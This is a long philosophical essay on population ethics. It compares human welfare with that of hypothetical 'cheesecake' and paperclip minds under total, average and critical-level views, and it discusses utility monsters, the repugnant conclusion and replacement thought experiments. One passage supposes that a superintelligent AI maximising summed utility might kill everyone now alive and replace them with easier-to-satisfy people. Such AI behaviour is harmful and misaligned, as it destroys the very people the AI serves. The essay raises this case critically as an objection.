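The simplest proposal is to score everyone's satisfaction on the same scale, with 0 for the worst outcome possible for that individual and 100 for the best. This assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, gives a counterexample in which an agent can only ever eat 62 cookies or 63. If it prefers 63, the extra cookie raises its score from 0 to 100, the same increase as someone else would get from having a fulfilling life instead of a long torture ending in death.

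Another proposal is to equalise the variance of each individual's scores, which measures how widely they spread across the possible outcomes. This requires listing the outcomes and deciding how much weight each one gets. Suppose a cheesecake mind gets everything it wants in half the outcomes and nothing in the other half, while a human's scores are spread evenly between the extremes. Equalising the variances makes the human's full range count for about 1.7 times as much as the cheesecake mind's. If the cheesecake mind instead gets what it wants in only one outcome in a hundred, its range counts for about three times as much as the human's. The mind is the same in both cases, so it seems odd that its satisfaction should count for more because we listed more outcomes in which it fails.

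Neither method works for a mind that gets what it wants in every possible outcome, such as the one that wants only for seven to be prime. Its range and variance are both zero, and they stay zero under any rescaling.

Shulman and Bostrom have broader objections to methods that give every agent an "equal say". A digital thermostat might get the same weight as a complicated mind. Emotion would play no role, although we ordinarily rely on it to judge how much somebody wants something. Powerful agents with good alternatives would also get no more weight than powerless ones, so the powerful might have little reason to cooperate. Setting the weights by bargaining power would fix the last problem, but Shulman and Bostrom think it comes close to "might makes right", and it wouldn't help someone who wants to assist the weak.

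Tomasik would use intensity instead when asking what matters in itself. On one version, we compare how strongly individuals feel their desires, perhaps by how hard it is for them to attend to anything else. This assumes that a baker's attention and a human's are amounts of the same thing. On another version, we compare the intensity of pleasure and displeasure, which requires the same assumption about feelings. The two versions can disagree because liking and wanting, as Tomasik notes, appear to be different brain systems. A mind could crave cheesecake intensely but enjoy it only mildly. The Global Priorities Institute also asks whether the duration of an experience should be measured in clock time or felt time, and whether a pain of fixed intensity could matter more in a more conscious mind.

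When people say that one person's loss is worse than another's, they seem to mean something closer to intensity than to equal range or equal variance. The equal-say methods are better suited to giving agents with conflicting aims a fair vote.

### A worked comparison

Suppose that a cheesecake mind wants one particular cheesecake to exist, gets it, and uses 1 unit of resources in total. A human uses 1,000 units and achieves 60% of their goals. If we score everyone on the same range, with 1 point for complete satisfaction, then 1,000 units of resources produce 1,000 points of satisfaction for cheesecake minds or 0.6 points for a human.

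If a human's desires instead count 5,000 times as much as a cheesecake mind's, the same resources produce either 1,000 points of cheesecake satisfaction or 3,000 points of human satisfaction, so the order reverses. The two options are equal when human desires count about 1,667 times as much (1,000 divided by 0.6). If cheesecake minds needed a tenth of the resources, that figure would be ten times higher.

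These sums set zero at the point where someone achieves none of their goals, but such a person may be well below the neutral level. If the neutral level is halfway up the range, the human is only 0.1 above it and the cheesecake mind is 0.5 above it. The table shows how many points 1,000 units would then produce, with cheesecake minds listed first.

| Weight on human desires | Zero at no goals achieved | Zero at half of goals achieved |
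|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1,000 against 0.6 | 500 against 0.1 |
| 5,000 times as much | 1,000 against 3,000 | 500 against 500 |

With zero at 60%, the human life would add nothing, whatever weight we gave it.

A factor like 5,000 is hard to justify. We can't get it from humans having many desires and the cheesecake mind having one, because we can count desires however we like (wanting a good dinner could be one desire or one for each course). Greater mental complexity might justify favouring a human over a thermostat, but not over a cheesecake mind, which is at least as intelligent as a human. Shulman and Bostrom mention Shelly Kagan's view that interests count for more in beings with higher moral status, but anyone applying it here would have to explain why humans have the higher status. The remaining possibility is that humans want or feel things more intensely, but nothing about cheesecake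 minds implies that.

### Minds built to be satisfied

A cheesecake mind needs a cheesecake to be satisfied. Shulman and Bostrom describe digital minds that would need even less, because they want only that at least fourteen stars exist, or that a particular red button is pressed at least once. They think a designer could probably make such minds endorse their desires as well.

If a satisfied preference is good in itself, we may be able to improve the world without creating new minds. Tomasik observes that giving everyone alive the additional preference that 2 + 2 = 4 would do so. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* considers a less trivial case, a pill that makes a happy person abandon their career, goals and loved ones but leaves them more satisfied over their lifetime. The essay suggests that taking the pill could be worse for someone who would rather keep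 their current attachments.

A more extreme case is a mind that wants only to live for one second and then die. With equal ranges, it gets as many points as a human who achieves everything they ever wanted. A computer that ran one such mind after another for eighty years would produce about 2.5 billion points, compared with 0.6 for the human in the example above. Tomasik considers a similar being, which exists for a millisecond and disappears once its preference is satisfied, and suggests counting how long each agent holds a preference. On that rule, the computer produces about 1.7 times as much as an eighty-year human life, rather than about four billion times as much, so the one-second minds still come out ahead. The rule also implies, perhaps counterintuitively, as Tomasik admits, that helping the old could matter more than helping the young, because the old have held their preferences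 for longer. The issue is hard to avoid. *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight* points out that anyone who wants to maximise the satisfaction of desires, and not just of their own present desires, has to compare desires that people hold at different times and for different durations.

A hedonist can say that the one-second mind had one second of whatever it felt, which may not be much. Whether dying on schedule benefits the mind is also doubtful, since it no longer exists once its wish comes true. So the case is mainly a problem for people who count satisfied preferences, although a hedonist may face a version with one-second bursts of ecstasy.

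According to *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, a superintelligent AI that maximised the summed utilities of whoever exists at any point in history might kill everyone now alive and replace them with people who are easier to satisfy. We could tell it to count only those who exist when it makes a decision, but then its aims would keep changing as people were born and died.

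Another response, described by Tomasik, is to care about giving beings what they want, not about producing satisfied preferences. Christoph Fehige similarly holds that we ought to satisfy the preferences of those who have them but have no duty to create satisfied beings. On this view, the fact that a desire would be easy to satisfy is no reason to create it. Accepting the view also means rejecting the total view's claim that adding a satisfied life makes the world better.

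### The utility monster and nine kinds of advantage

Nozick's utility monster (1974) is a being that gains far more utility from any sacrifice than the people making the sacrifice lose. If we ought to maximise total utility, it seems we should all let the monster eat us. Barta (2021), in *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters*, says the example is also a problem for the average view. This must be right when the population is fixed, since anything that raises the total then also raises the average.

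In Barta's mathematical description, a utility monster's gain from each additional unit of resources stays high, while an ordinary person's gain gets smaller. A single cheesecake mind with an all-or-nothing goal doesn't fit this description, because it gains nothing from more resources once it has its cake. But a growing population of cheesecake minds does fit, because every extra unit of resources produces another satisfied mind, so the gain never shrinks.

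Parfit doubted that we can imagine Nozick's utility monster at all. Its life would have to be millions of times as worth living as ours, and he compared this gap to the one between our lives and those of barely conscious creatures. He also noted that a very large population could produce a similar result without any such life. *Humans are utility monsters* responds that we already treat ourselves as the monster, because we give almost no weight to ants (of which there may be 10¹⁵) or nematodes. This comparison makes the monster easier to imagine, though we may be wrong to give ants so little weight.

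Shulman and Bostrom prefer the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at getting welfare from resources. They list nine ways digital minds might be super-beneficiaries.

- **Reproductive capacity:** software can be copied as fast as somebody can supply the hardware.
- **Cost of living:** if the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would buy 120 times as much life.
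- **Subjective speed:** digital minds could probably think thousands of times faster than we do, and perhaps millions, so a calendar year could contain thousands of years of experience.
- **Hedonic skew:** designers could remove boredom and much of the pain, so that more of life is pleasant.
- **Hedonic range:** pleasures could be more intense than any a human brain can produce.
- **Inexpensive preferences:** a mind might want only things that are easy to provide.
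- **Preference strength:** a mind might want things more strongly than humans can, if such comparisons make sense.
- **Objective goods and flourishing:** a mind could have more knowledge, achievement or friendship than any human.
- **Mind scale:** the most efficient size for a mind may be much smaller or much larger than ours.

Their argument about hedonic range is evolutionary. An animal can lose its whole reproductive future by staying in a fire for a few moments, but no single meal or mating matters as much per second. Natural selection may therefore have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, and a designer of minds would not have to copy this. On mind scale, they argue that if welfare grows more slowly than resource use as minds get bigger, huge numbers of tiny minds would yield the most welfare, and if it grows faster, a few giant minds would, so it would be something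 of a coincidence if the human size were best.

Only one of the nine, inexpensive preferences, depends on what the mind wants. A digital mind that loved music and its friends could also be inexpensive to run, fast and easy to copy, and Shulman and Bostrom expect that virtual reality could easily provide close analogues of love, knowledge and achievement. So most of the advantage that cheesecake minds have over humans in the worked comparison may come from being digital, and digital minds with humane values could have it too.

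### Whether copies count separately

Ten trillion cheesecake minds might be very much alike, especially if someone made them by copying a program. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences or one. He defends the first answer, which he calls Duplication, against the second, Unification. Under Unification, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, and torturing someone would be less bad, or not bad at all, if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed somewhere.

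Bostrom also argues from the possibility that the universe is infinite. If it is, every possible human brain state probably occurs somewhere whatever we do, so on Unification we could never cause any pain or pleasure. We also could not learn from experiments in the usual way. A reading of 2.7 kelvin for the cosmic background radiation is evidence about its temperature because accurate readings are much more common than mistaken ones, but Unification would count each distinct experience only once.

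The argument about torture is persuasive. The argument about infinity is less helpful to someone who adds up welfare, because one more pain does not increase an infinite total even if Duplication is true. Arnold Zuboff defends Unification with a case in which surgeons gradually swap the parts of two identical brains. Bostrom replies that there are two matching streams of experience throughout, regardless of which brain we say is which after the swap.

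If Duplication is true, 10¹³ cheesecake minds have 10¹³ streams of experience, however similar they are. Unification would change the count only for experiences that are exactly alike. Bakers with different dairies and collapsed cakes would still count separately, but ten trillion copies of a program running in step in identical virtual dairies would share one stream. In that case, a hedonist would give CHEESECAKE a total of 10 instead of 10¹⁴. The average welfare in MIXED would be about 70 instead of about 10, because humans would make up nearly the whole population.

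Bostrom treats the number of experiences and the number of persons as separate questions, and the average view needs an answer to both. The number of experiences may not even be a whole number. He imagines splitting every wire and component of a conscious computer lengthwise and insulating the halves from each other. Once neither half can affect the other, there are two computers and two streams of experience. He argues that if the insulation sometimes lets signals through, the number of identical experiences can in some cases be fractional. Someone who accepts all these counts might still think that the ten-trillionth copy adds little, but that would be a judgment about the value of variety.

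### If no fact settles the comparison

Sceptics deny that there is a common scale for satisfaction. Barta quotes Daniel Hausman's argument that differences in utility are arbitrary, so Nozick's monster is impossible. Barta replies that some objective goods do seem comparable, that we could build artificial agents whose minds are open to inspection, and that in practice we often have to act as if comparisons were possible. Inspection alone would not be enough, because we would still have to decide how much human pleasure each feature of a baker's mind corresponds to. The practical reply is stronger. Tomasik describes a billionaire who walks past a homeless girl without a coat. Buying her one would leave him slightly worse off, so it would not count as an improvement if improvements must leave nobody worse off. But hardly anyone would conclude that we cannot tell whether the coat would do more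 good than the money.

The sceptic can accept this and still have doubts about cheesecake minds. The billionaire and the girl have similar brains and bodies, and he can imagine being cold. We would have much less basis for comparing our satisfaction with that of a mind designed to want only cheesecake.

If there is no fact about how cheesecake welfare compares with human welfare, the total and average views can still rank worlds that contain only one kind of mind. Both views rank BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE above CHEESECAKE, since it has the same number of cheesecake minds and each is better off. If we also know that cheesecake minds have welfare above zero, the total view implies that adding some of them without making anyone worse off is an improvement. The average view doesn't settle whether adding them to a human population is an improvement, because that depends on whether they are better or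 worse off than the humans. Neither view can rank HUMAN against CHEESECAKE or MIXED.

Rough comparisons would restore much more of the total view than of the average view. Suppose that zero is the same for both kinds of mind, but all we know beyond that is that a cheesecake point is worth between a hundredth of a human point and a hundred human points. In human points, CHEESECAKE's total is then between 10¹² and 10¹⁶. HUMAN's is 8 × 10¹¹, so the total view ranks CHEESECAKE higher anywhere in that range. CHEESECAKE's average is between 0.1 and 1,000, and HUMAN's is 80, so the average view can't rank them.

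## What the total view says

The total view ranks worlds by their sum of welfare, N × Q. If a world has two kinds of inhabitant, we calculate N × Q for each kind and add the results. If we accept the welfare figures and the common scale, the totals for the four worlds are as follows.

| World | Calculation | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE | 10¹³ × 90 | 9 × 10¹⁴ |
| MIXED | 10¹⁰ × 70 + 10¹³ × 10 | 1.007 × 10¹⁴ |
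| CHEESECAKE | 10¹³ × 10 | 10¹⁴ |
| HUMAN | 10¹⁰ × 80 | 8 × 10¹¹ |

HUMAN comes last, with less than a thousandth of the welfare in BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE. We could argue that a cheesecake life is worth less to the one who lives it, but to make the two totals equal we would have to lower each inhabitant's score from 90 to 0.08. Discounting their pleasures by nine-tenths would not be nearly enough, so only a theory on which their lives have almost no welfare would put HUMAN ahead.

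The humans in MIXED hardly affect its total. Replacing them with seventy billion more cheesecake minds would leave the total unchanged. Even if each human had a welfare of −9,000, more than a hundred times as far below zero as a good human life is above it, MIXED would still have a larger total than HUMAN.

### How this differs from the repugnant conclusion

The total view implies the repugnant conclusion. According to this conclusion, for any population of at least ten billion people who all live very well, as in HUMAN, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even if its members had lives barely worth living. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* takes this form of it from Parfit's 1984 book. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, compares happiness to milk, since a vast heap of bottles with one drop in each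 could hold more milk than a smaller number of full ones.

CHEESECAKE gets its large total in a similar way, though a welfare of 10 may be more than a drop. Parfit distinguishes several ways in which a life could be barely worth living. It might be very short, its great goods might only just outweigh its great evils, or it might be drab, with nothing bad and very little good in it. He once suggested that muzak and potatoes might be the only good things in drab lives, but he came to think this too simple, because people like us could still compose long poems in our heads, and some political prisoners have lived fairly good lives in solitary confinement. He therefore imagines that the drab lives belong to beings with much simpler minds. Cheesecake minds are not simple, so a cheesecake mind at 10 probably has low welfare because its cakes often fail.

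Nobody in BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE has low welfare, so we can't object that following the total view sacrifices quality of life for a larger population. Anyone who still prefers HUMAN must be objecting to the content of the cheesecake minds' lives.

This affects the usual replies to the repugnant conclusion. Huemer accepts the conclusion and thinks that several biases explain why others don't, including that we are bad at imagining large numbers (*In Defence of Repugnance*, 2008). This bias may affect our reaction to CHEESECAKE. But suppose we shrink BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE to ten billion minds, the same number as in HUMAN. Its total is 9 × 10¹¹, which is still larger than HUMAN's. Since the populations are now equal, anyone who prefers HUMAN is not misjudging large numbers.

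Huemer also suspects that we judge worlds by asking which we would rather live in. This explanation is more plausible here than in the standard case, because most of us would soon be bored in a galaxy of dairies, while the cheesecake minds would not. Someone might allow for this and still think that a galaxy without music or friendship lacks something important, even if nobody there misses it. The total view counts only welfare, so it implies that this lack does not in itself make the galaxy worse.

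### Adding paperclip minds to a human world

Refusing to add up welfare may not be enough to avoid these results. Huemer derives the repugnant conclusion, and eventually the total view itself, from three principles that many people find plausible before they have any opinion about totals.

- **Benign addition:** if we make everyone in a world better off and also add new individuals whose lives are worth living, the result is better.
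- **Non-anti-egalitarianism:** if two worlds contain the same individuals, and one has a higher total, a higher average and a more equal distribution of welfare, that one is better.
- **Transitivity:** if one world is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.

Huemer's example contains only people, but the argument works equally well with minds that want only paperclips, if we assume that they are moral patients. Suppose that each of them wants clips of one particular colour, size and material. A purple plastic clip then does nothing for a mind that wants silver ones. (Otherwise each new clip would benefit them all, and their lives would soon be much more than barely worth living.)

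| Stage | Humans | Paperclip minds | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 at 80 | None | 80,000 | 80 |
| After the addition | 1,000 at 81 | 100,000 at 1 | 181,000 | About 1.8 |
| After sharing | 1,000 at 2 | 100,000 at 2 | 202,000 | 2 |

The addition makes every human slightly better off and creates 100,000 lives worth living, so it is an improvement under the benign addition principle. Sharing then takes 79 points from each human and gives one point to each paperclip mind. This raises the total and the average and makes everyone equal, so it is also an improvement. By transitivity, the last world is better than the first.

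Suppose an asteroid is approaching and we can save either the humans or the paperclip minds. Everyone has a welfare of 2, so it seems that we should save the paperclip minds, because there are more of them. Their total welfare is 200,000, two and a half times what the humans had at the start, but none of them cares about love, knowledge or right and wrong. In the standard repugnant conclusion, great books and symphonies might at least survive, though people would rarely enjoy them, whereas here nobody would be left to enjoy them.

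One critic of the total view gives the name "Genocidal Conclusion" to the claim that it could be extremely good for humans to die out, or to live worse and have fewer children, so that creatures with no interest in morality could have the resources. The name is a little unfair when applied to the asteroid case. Nobody kills anybody in that case, and many people who reject the total view would also save 100,000 individuals over 1,000 if each had the same amount to lose.

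The argument works just as well if the newcomers are mice, or humans with antisocial personality disorder. The human version ought to worry anyone who would save the original thousand, because it is hard to believe that we should let 100,000 people die because they lack sympathy for others. We might reasonably prefer not to create a population almost entirely of such people, but we can't infer from that preference whom to rescue once they exist. I suspect that people are reluctant to save the paperclip minds partly because they would not have wanted to create them.

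### Which premise to give up

Most opponents of the repugnant conclusion reject benign addition, as do average and critical-level views. Some critics also point out that people who could not look after another child usually decide not to have one, even if the child would probably survive the neglect and go on to have a life worth living. This is weak evidence, because parents have duties to any child they have, so we can condemn the neglect without thinking that the child's existence makes the world worse. Huemer argues for the principle on the grounds that everyone who would exist in either world has a self-interested reason to favour the addition. The humans gain a point each, and the paperclip minds get lives that are better for them than nothing.

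One could also reject the sharing step. Huemer points out that hardly anyone thinks equality is bad in itself. But someone might hold that the humans lose a higher kind of good than the paperclip minds gain. Parfit defends a similar view, that enough high-quality lives are better than any number of lives that are, in certain ways, much less good, even though each lesser life adds value, and the amount doesn't shrink as their number grows.

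The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from Gustaf Arrhenius. It uses a series of days that runs from wonderful ones to days of muzak and potatoes, each only marginally worse than the one before, perhaps by a single pinprick. If some number of the best days outweighs any number of the worst, then somewhere in the series there must be two almost identical kinds of day where some number of the better kind outweighs any number of the worse. Parfit replies that very different goods can be compared only imprecisely, so there need not be a sharp line.

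We can build such a series even across the apparently wide gap between Mozart and cheesecake, using minds that each care slightly less about music and slightly more about cheesecake than the one before. Parfit's view also gives us no reason to rank HUMAN above BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE unless delight in cheesecake is a lower kind of good, which the cheesecake minds would deny.

Rejecting transitivity is harder to defend. Suppose you think the world after sharing is better than the world after the addition, the world after the addition is better than the starting world, and the starting world is better than the world after sharing. Huemer argues that someone with these preferences would pay a small fee for each swap and end up back at the starting world with less money.

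The alien version of the argument has a weakness that the original lacks. Huemer states each principle "with respect to utility", and assumes the worlds are comparable in justice, freedom, knowledge and virtue. A world of paperclip minds is unlikely to match a human world in all of these. So a value pluralist can accept all three principles and agree that the last world is better in terms of welfare, but deny that it is better overall. One pluralist proposal gives weight to creating beings who care about things like friendship and knowledge.

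The same point limits what the formal results in population ethics prove about cheesecake. *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* (Budolfson and Spears 2022) reports proofs that nobody can avoid the repugnant conclusion without rejecting some other principle. *The Repugnant Conclusion* (Arrhenius and Andersson 2022) adds that the conclusion is a problem for every moral theory on which welfare matters at all when other things are equal. Pluralists must therefore still deal with it when they compare two human populations that differ only in welfare. But they need not accept that paperclip minds would be an improvement on humans, because other things are not equal in that comparison.

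### Minds that would do better than cheesecake minds

The total view gives cheesecake itself no value. Suppose each inhabitant of BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE uses one unit of resources to think and nine to make cheesecake. If we could redesign these minds to be equally happy without the cheesecake, the same resources would support ten times as many of them, and the total would rise from 9 × 10¹⁴ to 9 × 10¹⁵.

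The cheesecake minds would oppose this change because it would leave them with no cheesecake. Any welfare in a future they control would be a by-product of making cheesecake, so they would stop creating new minds once extra minds no longer helped to make more of it, however happy those minds would be.

For a hedonist who accepts the total view, the ideal use of resources is hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources. Some people prefer the term "Welfareans", meaning whatever beings would have the most welfare on the correct theory of welfare. This term makes it clearer that they are beings who matter, and it doesn't assume hedonism. If value always increases roughly in proportion to welfare, and the human species is not morally special, then the best possible universe is probably full of beings much better off than humans could be.

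Supporters of this argument worry that even a future that goes well for humans would be poor by this standard. Humans could look after themselves, but Welfareans can't ask for resources before they exist, and perhaps only a few eccentrics would create them. The future might then be less than 1% as good as it could have been. Most people don't want to fill the galaxy and might leave some room for Welfareans, but those who do may want to fill it with their own descendants or fellow believers. These predictions are guesses.

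Suppose the best use of the available resources would produce 10¹⁷ points of welfare. BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE then achieves 0.9% of that, CHEESECAKE 0.1% and HUMAN 0.0008%. The 10¹⁷ is invented, but any figure much larger than 9 × 10¹⁴ makes all four worlds look like near-total failures. So people who dislike the cheesecake future because it wastes the galaxy can't use the total view to defend a human one.

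The assumption that value grows in proportion to the number of beings is open to doubt, especially if they would all have the same experience. A supporter can reply that an enormous number of different experiences may be possible, with the worst only slightly less good than the best.

### Pleasure without happy lives

*Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don’t Control the Long-term Future* argues that maximising pleasure could produce something very different from the future full of happy lives that people drawn to the total view often picture. At present, only living things feel pleasure, so the usual way to get more of it is to improve somebody's life. With better technology, we might simulate the moment when a man's girlfriend accepts his proposal and run it on a loop, without simulating the relationship that led up to it. The most efficient way to produce pleasure might be to repeat,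 as often as possible, a butterfly's experience of sipping nectar from a marigold.

Maximizing total pleasure could also mean giving up company, because simulated people who interact may take more computing power than people who live alone. The essay compares this to online games, which slow down when players gather in one place. If a hundred players are far apart, the game needs a hundred connections to the server. If they all interact, it must also keep 4,950 pairs of players up to date. A world of solitary Robinson Crusoes could therefore contain more pleasure for the same computing power, even if each of them were slightly less happy.

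A hedonist might answer that only conscious beings feel pleasure, and that being conscious may require memories, plans and something like a life. The essay replies with an analogy. If someone claims that national income is what fundamentally matters, but admits that it would not be worth maximising if it stopped going along with welfare, they don't really believe their claim. Similarly, if you would not want to maximise pleasure if it did not come with happy lives, you care about something besides pleasure, even if the two always occur together in practice.

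The hedonist could instead say that pleasure counts only as part of a life. That would rule out the butterfly loop, but the hedonist would then have to explain what a life contributes, and the restriction might also exclude the pleasures of some animals. Counting satisfied preferences instead of pleasure brings back the problem of the one-second minds. A more sophisticated mind might want to go on existing, but its designers could leave that preference out. Otherwise, the hedonist has to accept that the butterfly loop would be better than any number of happy lives that produced less pleasure.

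This objection applies much more strongly to hedonium than to the cheesecake future. Cheesecake minds remember, learn and make long-term plans, so someone who wants pleasure to belong to a life has little reason to dismiss their pleasure. Someone with the stronger requirement that a good life also include friendship and art will still object.

### Killing everyone to make room

If happier beings could use our resources better, it seems a utilitarian should be willing to kill us and create them. Knutsson (2017) discusses two cases of this kind. In Suboptimal Earth, someone can kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth, and replace them with new beings, so that the future contains slightly more welfare. In Suboptimal Paradise, the victims live in a world with no suffering, and killing and replacing them would again raise total welfare. According to traditional utilitarianism, an act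 is right if and only if no available alternative produces a larger sum of welfare, which implies that the killing would be right in both cases.

Knutsson defends negative utilitarianism, the view that our only aim should be to minimise suffering. Critics often reject it because it seems to recommend painlessly destroying the world. Knutsson argues that traditional utilitarians are in no position to make this objection, because their own theory recommends killing everyone in other circumstances. He also thinks that killing to prevent something terrible is easier to justify than killing to create more happiness.

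Suppose that in MIXED, as in the earlier comparison, a human uses 1,000 units of resources and a cheesecake mind uses one. Killing the ten billion humans would free enough resources for another ten trillion cheesecake minds. The total would almost double, from 1.007 × 10¹⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁴.

The total view only ranks outcomes, so it does not by itself imply that anyone should do this. Tännsjö, in *Why Derek Parfit Had Reasons to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, assumes that we ought to produce the better of two worlds, other things being equal, if we can do so without violating a constraint such as the one against killing innocent beings. Someone who accepts both the total view and that constraint can say that the world without humans would be better but that we may not kill anyone to bring it about. A traditional utilitarian recognises no such constraint, so needs a different answer.

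richard_ngo (2019), in *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?*, put the problem to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum. A commenter called Halstead simply accepts the result. He thinks that our intuitions about particular cases are a poor test of a moral theory, since many of them are best explained by their usefulness to our ancestors, and that mathematics would not get far if mathematicians rejected proofs for being counterintuitive. In his view, the case for utilitarianism starts from two claims, that only subjective experience matters and that personal identity does not. Anyone who accepts both has little reason to mind if different individuals have the experiences. But people who object to the killing will probably doubt the claim about identity, so this reply may not move them.

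Knutsson also quotes a newspaper article in which Tännsjö looks forward to our replacement by wiser and more peaceful beings, and imagines a starry sky in which every light is a blissful robot. Tännsjö doesn't say anyone should kill us to bring this about. The picture is attractive partly because his robots have virtues we admire, and it would be much less attractive if they lacked those virtues.

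A second group of replies is practical. An attempt to kill everyone would probably fail or provoke a ruinous conflict, and utilitarians can usually achieve more by cooperating with people who have other values. They may also do more good if they train themselves never to consider mass murder. Knutsson answers that a dictator might one day be powerful enough to ignore everyone else's wishes. Even if it were best for most people to be firmly disposed against killing, the theory would still imply that the dictator was right to kill everyone if doing so produced the most welfare.

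Carl Shulman, who does not identify as a utilitarian, replies on the forum that we should not let one theory decide everything. He gives weight to common sense, pluralism and especially contractarian ideas, which concern terms that people with different aims could agree on. He thinks these weigh far more heavily against the killing than utilitarian considerations do in its favour. Agreeing with a point in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he adds that it would be absurdly overconfident to refuse existing beings even one galaxy out of billions. If the galaxies are equally useful, leaving them one would sacrifice less than a billionth of the value achievable on the total view.

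This is a sensible way to act when you are unsure which theory is true, but as Magnus Vinding points out in the same discussion, it does not defend pure utilitarianism. Wei Dai describes a case with little conflict between people with different values. Nearly all humans have become utilitarians and colonised the universe when someone invents a way to replace them with beings who have higher welfare. Utilitarianism seems to imply that they should volunteer to be replaced. Another commenter, Michael St Jules, finds this much less repugnant, because the humans act on their own beliefs and need not harm anyone else. If they were making way for cheesecake minds, many of us would presumably still think they were making a terrible mistake, even though nobody had violated their rights.

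## What average, critical-level and person-affecting views say

The average view also implies that it would be better if blissful cheesecake minds replaced us. This view ranks worlds by welfare per individual, Q, so BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE comes first with 90, followed by HUMAN with 80, MIXED with about 10.06 and CHEESECAKE with 10. HUMAN came last on the total view and comes second here because its inhabitants are better off on average than those of MIXED and CHEESECAKE, not because they are human or have humane values. A world containing only one cheesecake mind, with a welfare of 91, would rank above all four.

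Disputes about welfare matter much more here than on the total view. HUMAN ranks above BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE if we cut each cheesecake mind's welfare to just below 80, whereas on the total view we had to cut it almost to zero. Anyone who thinks delight in cheesecake is worth an eighth less than it feels can therefore rank HUMAN first.

In MIXED, the average falls from 80 to 10.06. The ten points that each human loses account for only about 0.01 points of that drop. Nearly all of it comes from adding ten trillion minds whose lives are worth living but less good than ours. The average would fall almost as far if those minds lived in another galaxy and no human ever heard of them.

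### Raising the average with misery

Suppose ten billion minds long for cheesecake but can never have it, and each has a welfare of −50. Adding ten billion more at −40 raises the average to −45. On the average view this is an improvement, even though every new life is bad for the one who lives it and nobody else benefits.

The problem also arises in good worlds. Suppose we have to add to HUMAN either a billion people at −10 or ten trillion cheesecake minds at 10. The first group brings the average down to about 72 and the second to about 10, so on the average view it is better to add the miserable people.

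One clear attraction of the average view is that numbers alone can't outweigh everything else. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, imagine ten billion people with a welfare of 1. We can raise them all to 2, or leave them as they are and create new people at 1.5. On the total view, creating the new people is better if there are enough of them. On the average view, helping the existing people is better however many we could create, because creating people at 1.5 would always leave the average below 1.5. So it may seem that a cheesecake future could never outweigh our interests merely by being enormous.

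### Everyone who exists anyway

So far, we have assumed that each of the four worlds contains everyone who ever exists. In reality, many humans and animals have already lived, and perhaps aliens too, and an average over all lives has to include them. Parfit found this absurd because it would make research into how well the ancient Egyptians lived relevant to whether we should have children.

Tarsney and Thomas use the term "background population" for those who will exist whichever option we choose. If there are N of them with an average welfare of b, and we add n lives at welfare w, the new average is (Nb + nw)/(N + n). Subtracting b gives the change in the average:

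n(w − b)/(N + n)

The table shows the effect of adding each world to a background of 10¹⁶ lives. For MIXED, we calculate n(w − b) separately for the two kinds of inhabitant and add the results.

| World | Average with no background | Change if the background averages 5 | Change if the background averages 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE | 90 | +0.085 | +0.070 |
| HUMAN | 80 | +0.000075 | +0.00006 |
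| MIXED | 10.06 | +0.0051 | −0.0099 |
| CHEESECAKE | 10 | +0.0050 | −0.0100 |

With a background average of 5, CHEESECAKE raises the average more than sixty times as much as HUMAN does, so it ranks above HUMAN. With a background average of 20, CHEESECAKE lowers the average, and HUMAN ranks higher again.

When N is much larger than n, N + n is almost the same whichever world we add, so the ranking depends only on n(w − b). This is the critical-level formula with b as the critical level. Tarsney and Thomas prove the general result. For any two populations, if the background is large enough, the average view ranks them as a critical-level view would, with the background's average as the critical level. (If the critical-level view rates them exactly equal, the theorem leaves open how the average view ranks them.)

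How large the background has to be depends on the two populations. Let X be the one that the critical-level view ranks higher and Y the other, with sizes |X| and |Y| and critical-level values V(X) and V(Y). The background is certainly large enough if its size exceeds

(|X| × V(Y) − |Y| × V(X)) / (V(X) − V(Y))

If the background lives average 5, about 140 billion of them, far fewer than the number of lives in CHEESECAKE itself, are enough to put CHEESECAKE ahead of HUMAN.

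### How large the background is

Carl Shulman sketched a similar argument in a 2014 blog post, as Tarsney and Thomas acknowledge. Past humans outnumber living ones, and past animals vastly outnumber both. Another generation like ours would therefore hardly change average welfare, but a large and very good future could change it millions of times as much.

The 2022 preprint of Tarsney and Thomas's *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* roughly estimates the size of the background population, the lives we cannot affect. One estimate assumes that only mammals have welfare, that 10¹¹ of them have been alive at any time in the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out, and that a tenth of them die and are replaced each year. That gives about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past lives. Counting all vertebrates over 500 million years gives about 5 × 10²⁰. Tarsney and Thomas argue that if there is life elsewhere,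 more than 99% of it is too far away for us ever to affect, so it also belongs to the background.

They also show that a large background population makes the average view much more sensitive to the number of future people. In their example, ten billion people can each give up half a point of welfare to make it more likely that 10¹⁷ people will exist later at a welfare of 2. With no background population, the sacrifice raises the expected average only if it increases the probability of survival by at least 1 in 4. With 10¹³ background lives averaging zero welfare, an increase of about 1 in 8,000 is enough, and with 10²⁰ such lives, about 1 in 40 million.

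We know much less about how well the background lives go. Tarsney and Thomas consider two possibilities. If most of the background consists of small, short-lived animals, their average welfare is probably close to zero and may be slightly negative. The average view then ranks outcomes much as the total view does, so CHEESECAKE beats HUMAN. If most of the background consists of advanced alien civilisations, the average could be almost anything. If it were 85, the average view would imply that adding ten billion flourishing humans makes the universe worse and that only BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE improves it.

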